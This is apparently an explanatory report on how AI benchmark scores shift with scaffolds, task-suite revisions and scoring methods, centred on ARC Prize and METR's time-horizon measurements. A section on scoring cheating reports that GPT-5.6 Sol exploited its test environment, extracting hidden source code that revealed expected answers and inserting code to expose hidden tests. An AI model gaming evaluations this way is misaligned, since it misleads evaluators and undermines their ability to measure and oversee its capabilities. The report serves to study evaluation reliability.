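After testing Astra, ARC Prize announced that it would report results from both scaffolds on its leaderboard and label each one. According to its testing policy, each scaffold is meant for a different evaluation question. Reporting both continues the standard series and shows what a model can do with its developer's features. It also shows when a low score is mainly due to the scaffold.

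The extra information is expensive. At list prices, Astra's six runs in the Standard harness cost about $240,000 and the six in the Provider Adapter harness another $118,000. Each run cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's policy. Time can be just as limiting. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the testing window was too short to run the model on ARC-AGI-3 at more than one effort level. An evaluator with a fixed budget may have to choose between a second scaffold and more models or repeated runs.

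Publishing two scores also doesn't stop people from quoting only one. OpenAI could choose the scaffold with the higher score and, within it, the best of six effort levels. TNW reports that an earlier draft of the announcement gave 98.6%, which matches the score at max effort.

Scaffold labels can get lost even on the evaluator's own website. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains both scaffolds, but in late November its *Results* page listed one score per model without a scaffold label. GPT-6 had 99.95% and Opus 5 had 30.16% in the same column. A reader who plotted that column against release dates would make the same mistake as the launch coverage.

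Each score needs a label for its task set as well as its scaffold. The Decoder presented Sol's 38.3% as beating Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the Semi-Private ones. Labelling only the scaffolds would not make those scores comparable.

### Matching the policy to the question

To track the progress of models, evaluators should use a fixed scaffold, so that a change in scaffold can't explain a rise in scores. This makes the increase from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% good evidence of a better model. But the increase also reflects skills that the scaffold happens to reward. ARC Prize observed that Astra's notes were unusually precise and dense, which is especially useful when a model can carry forward only its notes. Scores would depend less on this skill if the scaffold kept hidden reasoning for every model that has it, and evaluators could still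 hold the prompt, tools and budget constant.

The progress of deployed systems is a different quantity, best measured by testing the leading product available at each date with the settings customers use. Evaluators should not replace an old system's score with one from a later scaffold, since nobody could have used that combination at the time. They should also compare cost, which matters to a buyer even if the scores are equal. Astra's best result in the Provider Adapter harness was 28% cheaper than its best result in the Standard harness.

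For safety decisions, evaluators need an upper estimate of what a model could do, because underestimating it is the more dangerous error. They should therefore try several strong scaffolds with generous budgets and useful tools. TNW reports that a scaffold built by Nvidia took Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level, so the official score was far below the model's limit. In another scaffold, PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, and the model wrote game simulators and search programs. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together, so they are unsuitable for comparing models but relevant to what someone could do with Astra.

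Tuning a scaffold is reasonable for this purpose, because people who want to misuse a model can tune one too. The final test should still use tasks that the scaffold's builders have not seen, or the estimate may be as misleading as Opus 4.6's 97.1% score on a known game. Even then, a better scaffold may appear after the decision, so a safety threshold needs a margin above the highest score found so far.

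## What happened when METR revised its time-horizon suite?

When METR moved from Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0) to Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1) in January 2026, it added, removed and repaired tasks. It also replaced its evaluation infrastructure and changed the scaffold along with it. METR published the old and new estimates and ran some models on both infrastructures, so outsiders can check roughly how much each change mattered.

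### The formula behind a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time horizon, predict an agent's chance of success with a logistic formula:

*p* = σ(*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the chance that the agent completes a task, and *t* is the time the task takes a skilled human. The function σ turns any number into a probability. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that best match each agent's successes and failures. The value of *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, because when a task is that long, the difference between the logarithms is zero, and σ(0) is 0.5. The value of *β* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

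Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which implies a *β* between about 0.8 and 1. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a *β* of 0.86 has a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task, a 23% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 14% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

The formula depends only on the ratio of *h* to *t*. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be correct. Errors in human times distort the trend only if they differ between short and long tasks.

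The original suite had 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds and seven machine-learning research tasks that take eight hours each. The other 97 tasks were mostly from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, and ranged from one minute to 30 hours. Some tasks are close variants, so METR groups them into families and weights each task by the inverse square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

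METR says each agent typically attempts a task eight times. To get a confidence interval, METR recalculates the horizon on 10,000 random samples of the task families, tasks and runs. It estimates the doubling time by fitting a trend line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons.

### The new suite

METR added 73 tasks to the original 170 and removed 15, bringing the total to 228. It also updated 53 of the tasks it kept: 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time, and 13 got both. That left 102 tasks unchanged, which made up 60% of the old suite and 45% of the new one.

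All the added tasks came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper. METR generally removed or updated a task because its description was confusing, its scoring had errors or an agent could easily get credit without doing the work.

| | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
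| Models with estimates | 33 | 14 |
| Infrastructure | Vivaria | Inspect |

Adding more long tasks made the estimates of the newest models' horizons more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the length of the rest. The intervals reflect the choice of tasks and the variation between runs, but not any error in these estimated lengths.

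### Old and new estimates

METR's announcement gives both estimates for seven models. The table shows them in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
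| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The time-horizon estimates fell for both GPT-4 versions and rose for all five models from 2025. Six of the new estimates are within the old confidence intervals, but the one for the November version of GPT-4 is just below its old interval. These figures are from January, before METR's correction in March.

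GPT-5 gained 76 minutes, or about 0.6 doublings, while the November version of GPT-4 lost 5 minutes, or 1.2 doublings. GPT-4's change matters more for the trend because the trend line uses logarithms.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 earlier models. Some were no longer public, and others, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed major scaffold changes before they could use tools. METR also skipped models that were far behind the leading ones at release, since these were unlikely to affect the trend.

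METR never ran two of the 14 models, o1-preview and a March 2023 version of GPT-4, on Inspect. It tested them on the new tasks with Vivaria before OpenAI retired them. The GPT-4 model in the table, whose time horizon fell 35%, appears from its name to be the March version. If so, Inspect can't have caused the drop.

### Vivaria against Inspect

To measure the effect of the new infrastructure, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems.

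| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | +5% |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | −7% |

METR then used a paired t-test to compare each model's two scores on each task, which controls for differences in task difficulty. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria. If the infrastructure made no difference and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, two or more of five independent tests would show a significant difference only about 2% of the time. At least one of the differences is therefore probably real.

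METR also tested each task for a difference between Vivaria and Inspect across the five models. Three tasks showed a significant difference, fewer than the eight or so that chance could produce among 170. Scores were higher with Vivaria on 51 tasks and with Inspect on 31, an imbalance METR attributes mainly to GPT-4o and o3. METR examined the outlying tasks and found no systematic cause.

METR's explanation is that the two models were sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and that Vivaria's scaffold happened to suit them slightly better. The comparison therefore measures the infrastructure and the scaffold together and can't separate their effects.

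METR also ran o3 on the new suite with both systems, which gives all four combinations.

| o3's horizon | Vivaria | Inspect | Effect of Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old suite | 94 min | 78 min | −17% |
| New suite | 116 min | 119 min | +3% |
| Effect of the new suite | +23% | +53% | |

o3's horizon rose by 27%, from 94 to 119 minutes, when METR changed both the task suite and the infrastructure. If METR had changed the suite first, the new tasks would seem to lengthen the horizon by 23%, and the switch from Vivaria to Inspect would seem to add only 3%. If it had switched to Inspect first, the horizon would have dropped by 17% before the new suite raised it by 53%. METR's conclusion that infrastructure explains a relatively small share of the changes is correct for o3 on the new suite, but on the old suite the effect of infrastructure was almost as large as that of the new tasks.

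Some of this interaction may be noise. METR's confidence intervals for the four estimates overlap widely, but they are too wide for comparing the two systems because they also include variation from the choice of tasks. Both systems ran the same tasks, so only the variation between runs matters here.

A rough calculation shows how large that variation could be. According to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in the original suite take between one and four hours, or about one task for every 10% increase in the horizon. Suppose a third of the roughly 100 tasks longer than a minute have mixed results, as GPT-5's did near its horizon. With eight runs per task, the random error is then about 0.8 tasks, or 8% of the horizon. An interaction combines four such estimates, so its standard error is about 17%. The suite effect is 24% larger with Inspect than with Vivaria, a difference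 of little more than one standard error.

The evidence from the other two models with all four estimates is mixed. Inspect lowered GPT-4o's horizon by a third on the old suite but only from about 6 to 5 minutes on the new one, a pattern similar to o3's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's four estimates are all between 56 and 59 minutes, so neither change made much difference for it. Inspect may have had less effect on the new suite because METR's repairs removed unclear task descriptions, for which the wording of the scaffold's prompts had mattered. But the difference between the suites could also be chance.

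The infrastructure may have affected the trend more than the average horizon, because GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models, lost the most. A line fitted to the five models' estimates on the old tasks gives a doubling time of 122 days with Vivaria and 105 days with Inspect. This is weak evidence, since there are only five models and GPT-4o lost less on the new suite. The two GPT-4 versions are consistent with it, though, because the November version, which presumably ran on Inspect, fell much further than the March version, which ran on Vivaria.

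### Doubling times

METR compared the trends over three periods.

| Models released | Doubling time, TH1.0 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days (hybrid) | 1.9 in both |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 2.2, then 2.8 |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 3.4, then 4.1 |

The doubling time since 2023 is 165 days under TH1.0 and 131 days under TH1.1, a cut of roughly 20%. METR describes this as "20% more rapid" progress, but the number of doublings per year rises by 26%. The horizon grows 4.6-fold per year under TH1.0 and 6.9-fold under TH1.1.

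The difference shifts forecasts by about six months. If time horizons kept growing from Opus 4.5's at the rate since 2023, they would reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) around March 2028 under TH1.0 and around September 2027 under TH1.1.

The TH1.1 trend since 2019 is a *hybrid trend*. It combines TH1.0 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which have no TH1.1 estimates, with TH1.1 estimates for later models. The doubling time barely changes, although the points fit a straight line slightly less well.

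This agreement is weaker evidence of comparability than it seems, because both fits include the same three early points. These points strongly affect the slope because they are so far from the others in time. A line fitted only to the seven models with both estimates gives a doubling time of 174 days under TH1.0 and 138 days under TH1.1. Adding GPT-2 to both sets, with the two-second horizon that Kwa and colleagues estimated, changes the doubling times to 195 and 187 days, which reduces the difference from 36 days to 8.

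METR mentions that it used different sets of models for the two trends since 2023. With the same seven models in both, the doubling time still falls by 21%, so the choice of models probably isn't the main reason for the drop.

About three-quarters of the change in the seven-model slope comes from the two GPT-4 estimates, and the rest comes from the five models released in 2025. The trend is therefore faster mostly because the two GPT-4 horizons fell by a few minutes, which lowered the estimate of what models could do in 2023. In the series since 2019, the same GPT-4 models are closer to the middle, so a change in their horizons hardly affects the slope.

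### Did the new tasks differ in difficulty?

METR's explanation, a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks, is plausible because METR had no rigid rule for selecting them. But to explain the results, the new tasks would have to be relatively hard for AI among those that take humans a few minutes and relatively easy among those that take hours. If they were uniformly harder or easier than old tasks of the same human length, every horizon should have moved in the same direction.

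Kwa and colleagues had expected the slope to be more reliable than any single horizon. They reasoned that tasks that take humans the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a sample that is unusually easy or hard for AI should raise or lower all models' horizons together. That reasoning works if the sample is equally easy or hard at every task length, but TH1.1 moved the horizons of older and newer models in opposite directions.

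Fithian found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, so even a small change in the difficulty of tasks in this range could move a horizon there by a large factor. All the estimates that fell are in this range. Both versions of GPT-4 started between 5 and 9 minutes, and GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to about 5. A small difference between the old and new tasks could therefore be enough to produce these large drops.

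Chance is another possible explanation for the faster trend. TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days since 2023 is barely inside TH1.0's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval measures how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept many of the old ones. If the two suites had no tasks in common, the difference between the doubling times would be about 1.4 standard errors. If the new suite were the old one plus more tasks of the same kind, it would be more than three. The actual overlap is between these cases, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole change, though it could.

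Errors in the human completion times for long tasks could also have steepened the trend. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR shortly before the revision, was not very worried about such errors because the suite's task lengths span a roughly 10,000-fold range. But he passed on a colleague's warning that METR might misjudge the acceleration in 2025 if it systematically over- or underestimated how long the long tasks take humans.

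The warning applies more strongly to the trend since 2023, which covers a much smaller range. The horizon doubled 6.5 times between GPT-4's 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. If errors in human times had made the newest models' horizons twice as long as they should be, one of those doublings would be spurious, and the doubling time would be about 155 days instead of 131. That would account for about two-thirds of the difference from TH1.0. Nobody knows whether the error is that large, or whether the estimates are too long or too short.

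ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the results. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, which is too little to explain METR's change. The horizons were much less robust, rising by 28–47% when failed human attempts were included and changing by a factor of 2.3 under a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish faster and make those tasks look too short. This could change the doubling time.

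Repairs to the original tasks may also have steepened the trend, although METR's explanation focuses on the new tasks. METR removed or updated 68 of the original 170 tasks (40%). As on FrontierMath, correcting a task's scoring mainly helps models that can solve it, usually the newer ones, while closing a loophole lowers the scores of models that used it.

METR's public data would allow a more direct test. An analyst could fit the horizons on the 102 unchanged tasks, then add the repaired tasks, and finally the new ones. If the doubling time changed only at the last step, the result would support METR's explanation. If it changed when the repaired tasks were added, the repairs would be a better explanation. A change on the 102 tasks alone would point to the infrastructure, noise or the effect of the removals. The analyst would have to use the same models throughout and keep the task weights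 constant, since adding tasks to a family reduces the weight of those already in it.

### The 16-hour ceiling

The greater precision for the newest models did not last long. Three weeks after the revision, METR published a 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The upper end of the interval was 5.5 times the estimate, a wider margin than Opus 4.5 had under the old suite. David Rein of METR warned readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate was twice that for GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier, but Lee explains that the data could not show whether this acceleration was real.

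METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report in The Decoder, gives the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

The logistic formula shows why having so few long tasks is a problem. If a model solves nearly every task, a horizon of 50 hours may fit the results almost as well as one of 20. If it solves every task, any longer horizon fits at least as well, so the results set a lower limit but no upper one. More runs on the same tasks would not help, because they would only show more precisely that the model can solve them.

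For the same reason, TH1.1's trend became harder to extend. By the summer, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without time horizons. METR gives limited capacity as a general reason for such gaps, but it also publishes only estimates it is confident in.

### Forecasts and the next suite

Forecasters began using the revised suite within months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew on TH1.1 for its April 2026 forecasts, in which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The doubling time since 2023 is 4.3 months on TH1.1, which is within that range, compared with 5.4 months on TH1.0.

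Such forecasts have uncertain inputs besides the doubling time. According to METR's January note, the AI Futures model is highly sensitive to how much each successive doubling speeds up or slows down. Changing that parameter alone can move the predicted date of the first "automated coder" from 2028 to 2050, a far larger shift than the change of suite would cause in a simple extrapolation. There is little data on this parameter, and a suite that can't measure horizons above 16 hours adds hardly any.

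The group has since updated its April forecasts, after a METR report on AI research inside Anthropic, as thezvi describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported on METR's next suite, which includes tasks that require judgment. The models did poorly on those tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

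The new suite seems to measure horizons above the old ceiling. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives second-hand figures from a report in The Information: GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time is about 110 days, which is shorter than TH1.1's 131 days since 2023 but longer than its 89 days since 2024, so whether it means faster or slower progress depends on the period it covers.

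Combining the two suites would give yet another doubling time. Going from 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 40 hours for Astra in September 2026 is 2.9 doublings in a little over nine months, or one every 97 days. Like the hybrid trend, this estimate is weak because it treats horizons from different suites as if they were on one scale. It uses only two points, one from each suite, so any shift in level between the suites would count entirely as growth.

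## What if only the scoring or the statistical model changes?

Published scores can change even if nobody reruns a model, because they also depend on how evaluators calculate them from the stored results. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fits a curve to each model's results. The runs, tasks and infrastructure stayed the same, but the 50% time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

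### A penalty on the slope

METR fits two values for each model's logistic curve, the 50% horizon *h* and the slope *β*. METR meant to choose the values with the highest *log-likelihood*, a measure of how probable the observed results are under a given curve. A METR research note by Alexander Barry explains that the software had instead maximised this quantity:

10 × log-likelihood − *β*²

The second term is a penalty on steep curves. Statisticians use such penalties, called *regularisation*, to stop a fit from following noise, but METR had no good reason to pull its slopes towards zero. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, so METR raised the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

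The penalty applied only to the slope, so the curve still had to predict the right overall number of successes. A curve that is too shallow does this by predicting too few successes on short tasks and too many on long ones. In effect, it pivots around a point in the middle. If the pivot is at task length *t*₀, where the model succeeds with probability *p*₀, the horizon is given by:

ln *h* = ln *t*₀ + ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)) / *β*

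A strong model succeeds more than half the time at the pivot, so the last term is positive and a smaller *β* lengthens the horizon. For a weak model, the term is negative and a smaller *β* shortens the horizon. The table shows three invented models whose curves pivot at one hour. Their slope is 0.8 with the penalty and 1.0 without it.

| Success on one-hour tasks | 50% horizon, with and without penalty | 80% horizon, with and without penalty |
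|---|---|---|
| 70% (strong model) | 173 min, 140 min (−19%) | 31 min, 35 min (+14%) |
| 50% | 60 min, 60 min | 11 min, 15 min (+41%) |
| 30% (weak model) | 21 min, 26 min (+24%) | 3.7 min, 6.4 min (+75%) |

METR's real results followed the same pattern. Removing the penalty lowered the strongest models' 50% horizons and tended to raise weak models' 50% horizons. It generally raised 80% horizons, especially for earlier models.

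The correction therefore also slows the trend slightly. Cutting Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% removes 0.3 of the 6.5 doublings since GPT-4, which would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to about 138. Any rise in GPT-4's horizon would lengthen it a little more.

The effect on a single model can be more noticeable. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its page on 20 February and made the correction 11 days later. The usual figure of 12 hours for this model's time horizon is the corrected one. If the correction cut the horizon by 20%, the page originally showed 15 hours.

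### Why solving more tasks can shorten a horizon

Barry also tested what would happen if Opus 4.6 had solved every task that takes a person less than 15 minutes. These results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

Log-likelihood heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. In Barry's example, a model solves only 90% of a set of easy tasks for which the curve predicts 99.9%. The average loss per run is then 0.69, compared with 0.33 if the curve had predicted 90%. Language models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a shallower curve gives these failures a higher probability. The best-fitting curve is therefore shallower than it would be without them.

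The published horizons imply a slope of about 0.59 for the real results and about 0.95 for the altered ones. These slopes give the following chances of success:

| Task length | Real results | All tasks under 15 minutes solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 37% |

The model's results on long tasks are identical in both columns, but the predictions for those tasks differ because a single slope has to fit tasks of all lengths. The suite also has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there are few failures to lower the curve at long task lengths. Barry found a substantial drop only for Opus 4.6, probably because it was closest to the suite's upper limit.

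This weakness also affects task revisions. If maintainers repair a faulty two-minute task and the best model now solves it, that model's 50% horizon could get shorter.

### Other curves for the same results

Barry fitted eleven alternative models to the same runs. One multiplies every predicted chance of success by 0.995, so that a model always has some chance of failing. Another uses a Weibull curve, which engineers use to predict when parts will fail. A third gives all AI models the same slope. Others are simple moving averages or flexible lines without a fixed formula. For four of the curves, Barry's results imply roughly these horizons for Opus 4.6:

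| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected curve | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min |

Across all the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Other models' horizons generally varied less. The alternative estimates for Opus 4.6 stay within METR's wide confidence interval. But most of the alternative methods give recent models a shorter 50% horizon than METR's method does, so METR's estimates for those models are more likely to be too high than too low.

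To compare the curves, Barry used *cross-validation*, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit. For each AI model, he left out each family of similar tasks in turn, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. The shared slope gave the smallest errors on both of his measures, which suggests that separate slopes mostly add noise. Fithian confirmed this with METR's public data, where the shared slope did better than METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures.

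A shared slope would make the trend simpler. The ratio between a model's 80% and 50% horizons depends only on the slope, so it would be the same for every model, and both horizons would have the same doubling time. But each new model would slightly change all the earlier horizons, much as Epoch's capability index changes when Epoch re-estimates it. METR now fits each model separately, so adding a new one doesn't change the old estimates.

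Fithian's own curves predict results better still, because they allow for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. They move some horizons in that region outside METR's original 95% intervals. Fithian also estimated an ability score for each model, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost matched METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, more closely than Fithian's horizons did. METR's trend may therefore track ability on these tasks better than it tracks the task length a model can manage.

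### Leaving out the public tasks

An analyst can also drop tasks from the calculation without running any new evaluations. About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. An analyst might exclude the public tasks in case their solutions have leaked into training data.

For most models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That drop is about 0.7 doublings, or three months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

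Four RE-Bench tasks account for nearly all of the drop:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Code-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Scaling laws | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing an embedding | 50% | 100% |

Barry thinks these results are legitimate, though they could suggest a leak. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. These tasks involve optimisation, which Opus 4.6 also does especially well in other tests. If Barry is right, excluding the tasks removes real evidence of the model's ability, and the large drop mainly shows how much a horizon near the end of the suite depends on a few tasks.

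### Errors in human times

The human times on the horizontal axis are uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates made without a successful attempt are within a factor of four. Fithian reports that 29% of the tasks, including most of the longest ones, rely on an expert's estimate.

Random errors in METR's estimates of task length make the longest estimates too long on average, since some tasks rank among the longest only because METR overestimated them. A model gets too much credit for solving a "16-hour" task that really takes eight hours. This inflates the 50% horizons of the best models, while the 80% horizons tend to be too short.

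In one of two corrections, Barry treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't fully explain their long horizons.

The other method, SIMEX, adds more random error to the task times, measures how the horizons respond, and extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizons without any error. This lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. With a shared slope, the adjusted horizon is 7 hours 51 minutes, so the choice of curve matters much less after this correction. But the adjustment is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much error as the data already contain, the horizons rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. He can't rule out any correction between 0% and 60%.

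SIMEX hardly changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so errors in task times probably make recent growth look too fast. The effect is small over a longer period. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% removes 0.6 of the 7.7 doublings since GPT-4 and lengthens the doubling time by about 9%. ErnestScribbler also found robust doubling times, using a different method. In that analysis, including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

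### Does cheating count as success?

A scoring rule can matter far more than the choice of curve, as METR found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

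METR calculated Sol's horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about 4.6 doublings, or 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The way cheating is scored also changes the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that, under the standard rule, Sol is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put Sol far ahead of Opus 4.6.

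Each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task within the rules. This can understate the model's ability, because Sol might have solved some of these tasks honestly without the shortcut. Counting cheating as success gives credit for finding a flaw in the test, which may take much less than the hours of work the task was meant to require.

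Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on other tasks of the same length. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, this rule removes likely failures and inflates the horizon. The rule also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, which explains why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

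METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, which fits the lowest figure best. The standard rule is also the right one for the trend, because METR has applied it to earlier models. But even a constant rule can give inconsistent results if cheating becomes more common or harder to detect. METR believes task wording and scaffold prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so changing either could change scores under this rule.

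### What stored runs can and cannot fix

When only the analysis changes, maintainers can recalculate the whole series by applying the new method to every stored run, including runs of models that companies have since retired. All the horizons then come from one method, so the change can't create a break between old and new models. METR could do this in March because the correction needed only the task times, the weights and the record of successes and failures. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, which let Fithian rebuild the chart independently.

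However, the old figures are still in circulation, and readers who compare them with corrected ones can reintroduce the break that METR removed. METR's January announcement gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, and the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 is 2.2 times as long. If the correction also lowered Opus 4.5's figure by 20%, the ratio between the two corrected figures is 2.8.

Changing a rule on cheating requires full transcripts of the runs, not only their final scores. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review before deciding on the final score. An evaluator who has kept the transcripts can apply a different rule to old runs and also search them with a better detector. If the better detector were used only on new runs, it would lower only the newest scores and make progress look slower.

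Stored runs can't show what a model would have done in a different situation. If Sol cheated on a task, no analysis of that attempt can show whether it would have succeeded without cheating. To find out, METR would have to close the loophole and run the model again. Testing a larger token budget or a new scaffold would also require new runs.

Correcting errors in the human completion times generally requires timing people again. An exception may be the bias that would arise if harder tasks went to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data on whether this happened, and if METR has it, METR could correct for the bias by restating its results. But for tasks that no person has completed under timed conditions, METR would need to pay people to try them.

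Reanalysis also cannot make up for a shortage of tasks, which Barry considers the largest source of uncertainty. More runs on the same tasks would add little because repeated runs usually have the same outcome. Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures, whereas METR's curve with a shared slope would predict about 60% if runs were independent. Cross-validation can also compare curves only on task lengths that the suite contains. There are no results for tasks longer than 30 hours, so it cannot test whether difficulty for AI keeps rising with human time at the same rate beyond that length.

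## How can two versions be put on one scale?

When a revision changes the tasks, stored results can't show what an old model would score on the new version, so maintainers need a rule that converts old scores into new ones. They can estimate this rule only from something the two versions share, such as models that ran on both or tasks that appear in both. Exam boards have long faced the same problem, because they write new questions every year and still have to hold each year's candidates to the same standard.

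*Equating* is the strict form of such linking, and it lets readers use scores from the two versions interchangeably. Kolen and Brennan's textbook *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking* (2014) reserves the word for test forms built to the same specifications. An equating rule must also be symmetric, so that converting a score to the other form and back returns the original score. Estimating the rule from a different group of test-takers must give the same rule. Test-takers should also have no reason to prefer one form over the other, which rules out equating a noisy form with a precise one.

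METR's two suites do not meet these conditions, because METR chose the tasks without a fixed rule and the new suite measures strong models more precisely. At most, one can estimate a link between them, which gives the typical new score for a model with a given old score.

### Three ways to collect the data

In a *single-group design*, the same test-takers take both forms, so differences in their results come from the forms or from chance. The design suits AI models better than people, because people get tired or learn from the first form, while a model starts each run afresh. It only works if the old models are still available. METR used this design when it re-estimated 14 models on the new suite.

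In a *random-groups design*, each form goes to a random half of the test-takers. With thousands of pupils, the two halves have almost the same average ability, but with a few AI models they don't. The old horizons of the seven models in METR's January comparison have a standard deviation of about 2.1 doublings. If METR split 14 such models at random into two groups of seven, the group averages would typically differ by about 1.1 doublings by chance. The revision changed the average of the seven models by less than 0.1 doublings. Evaluators can still assign each run of a model at random, for example to the old or new infrastructure.

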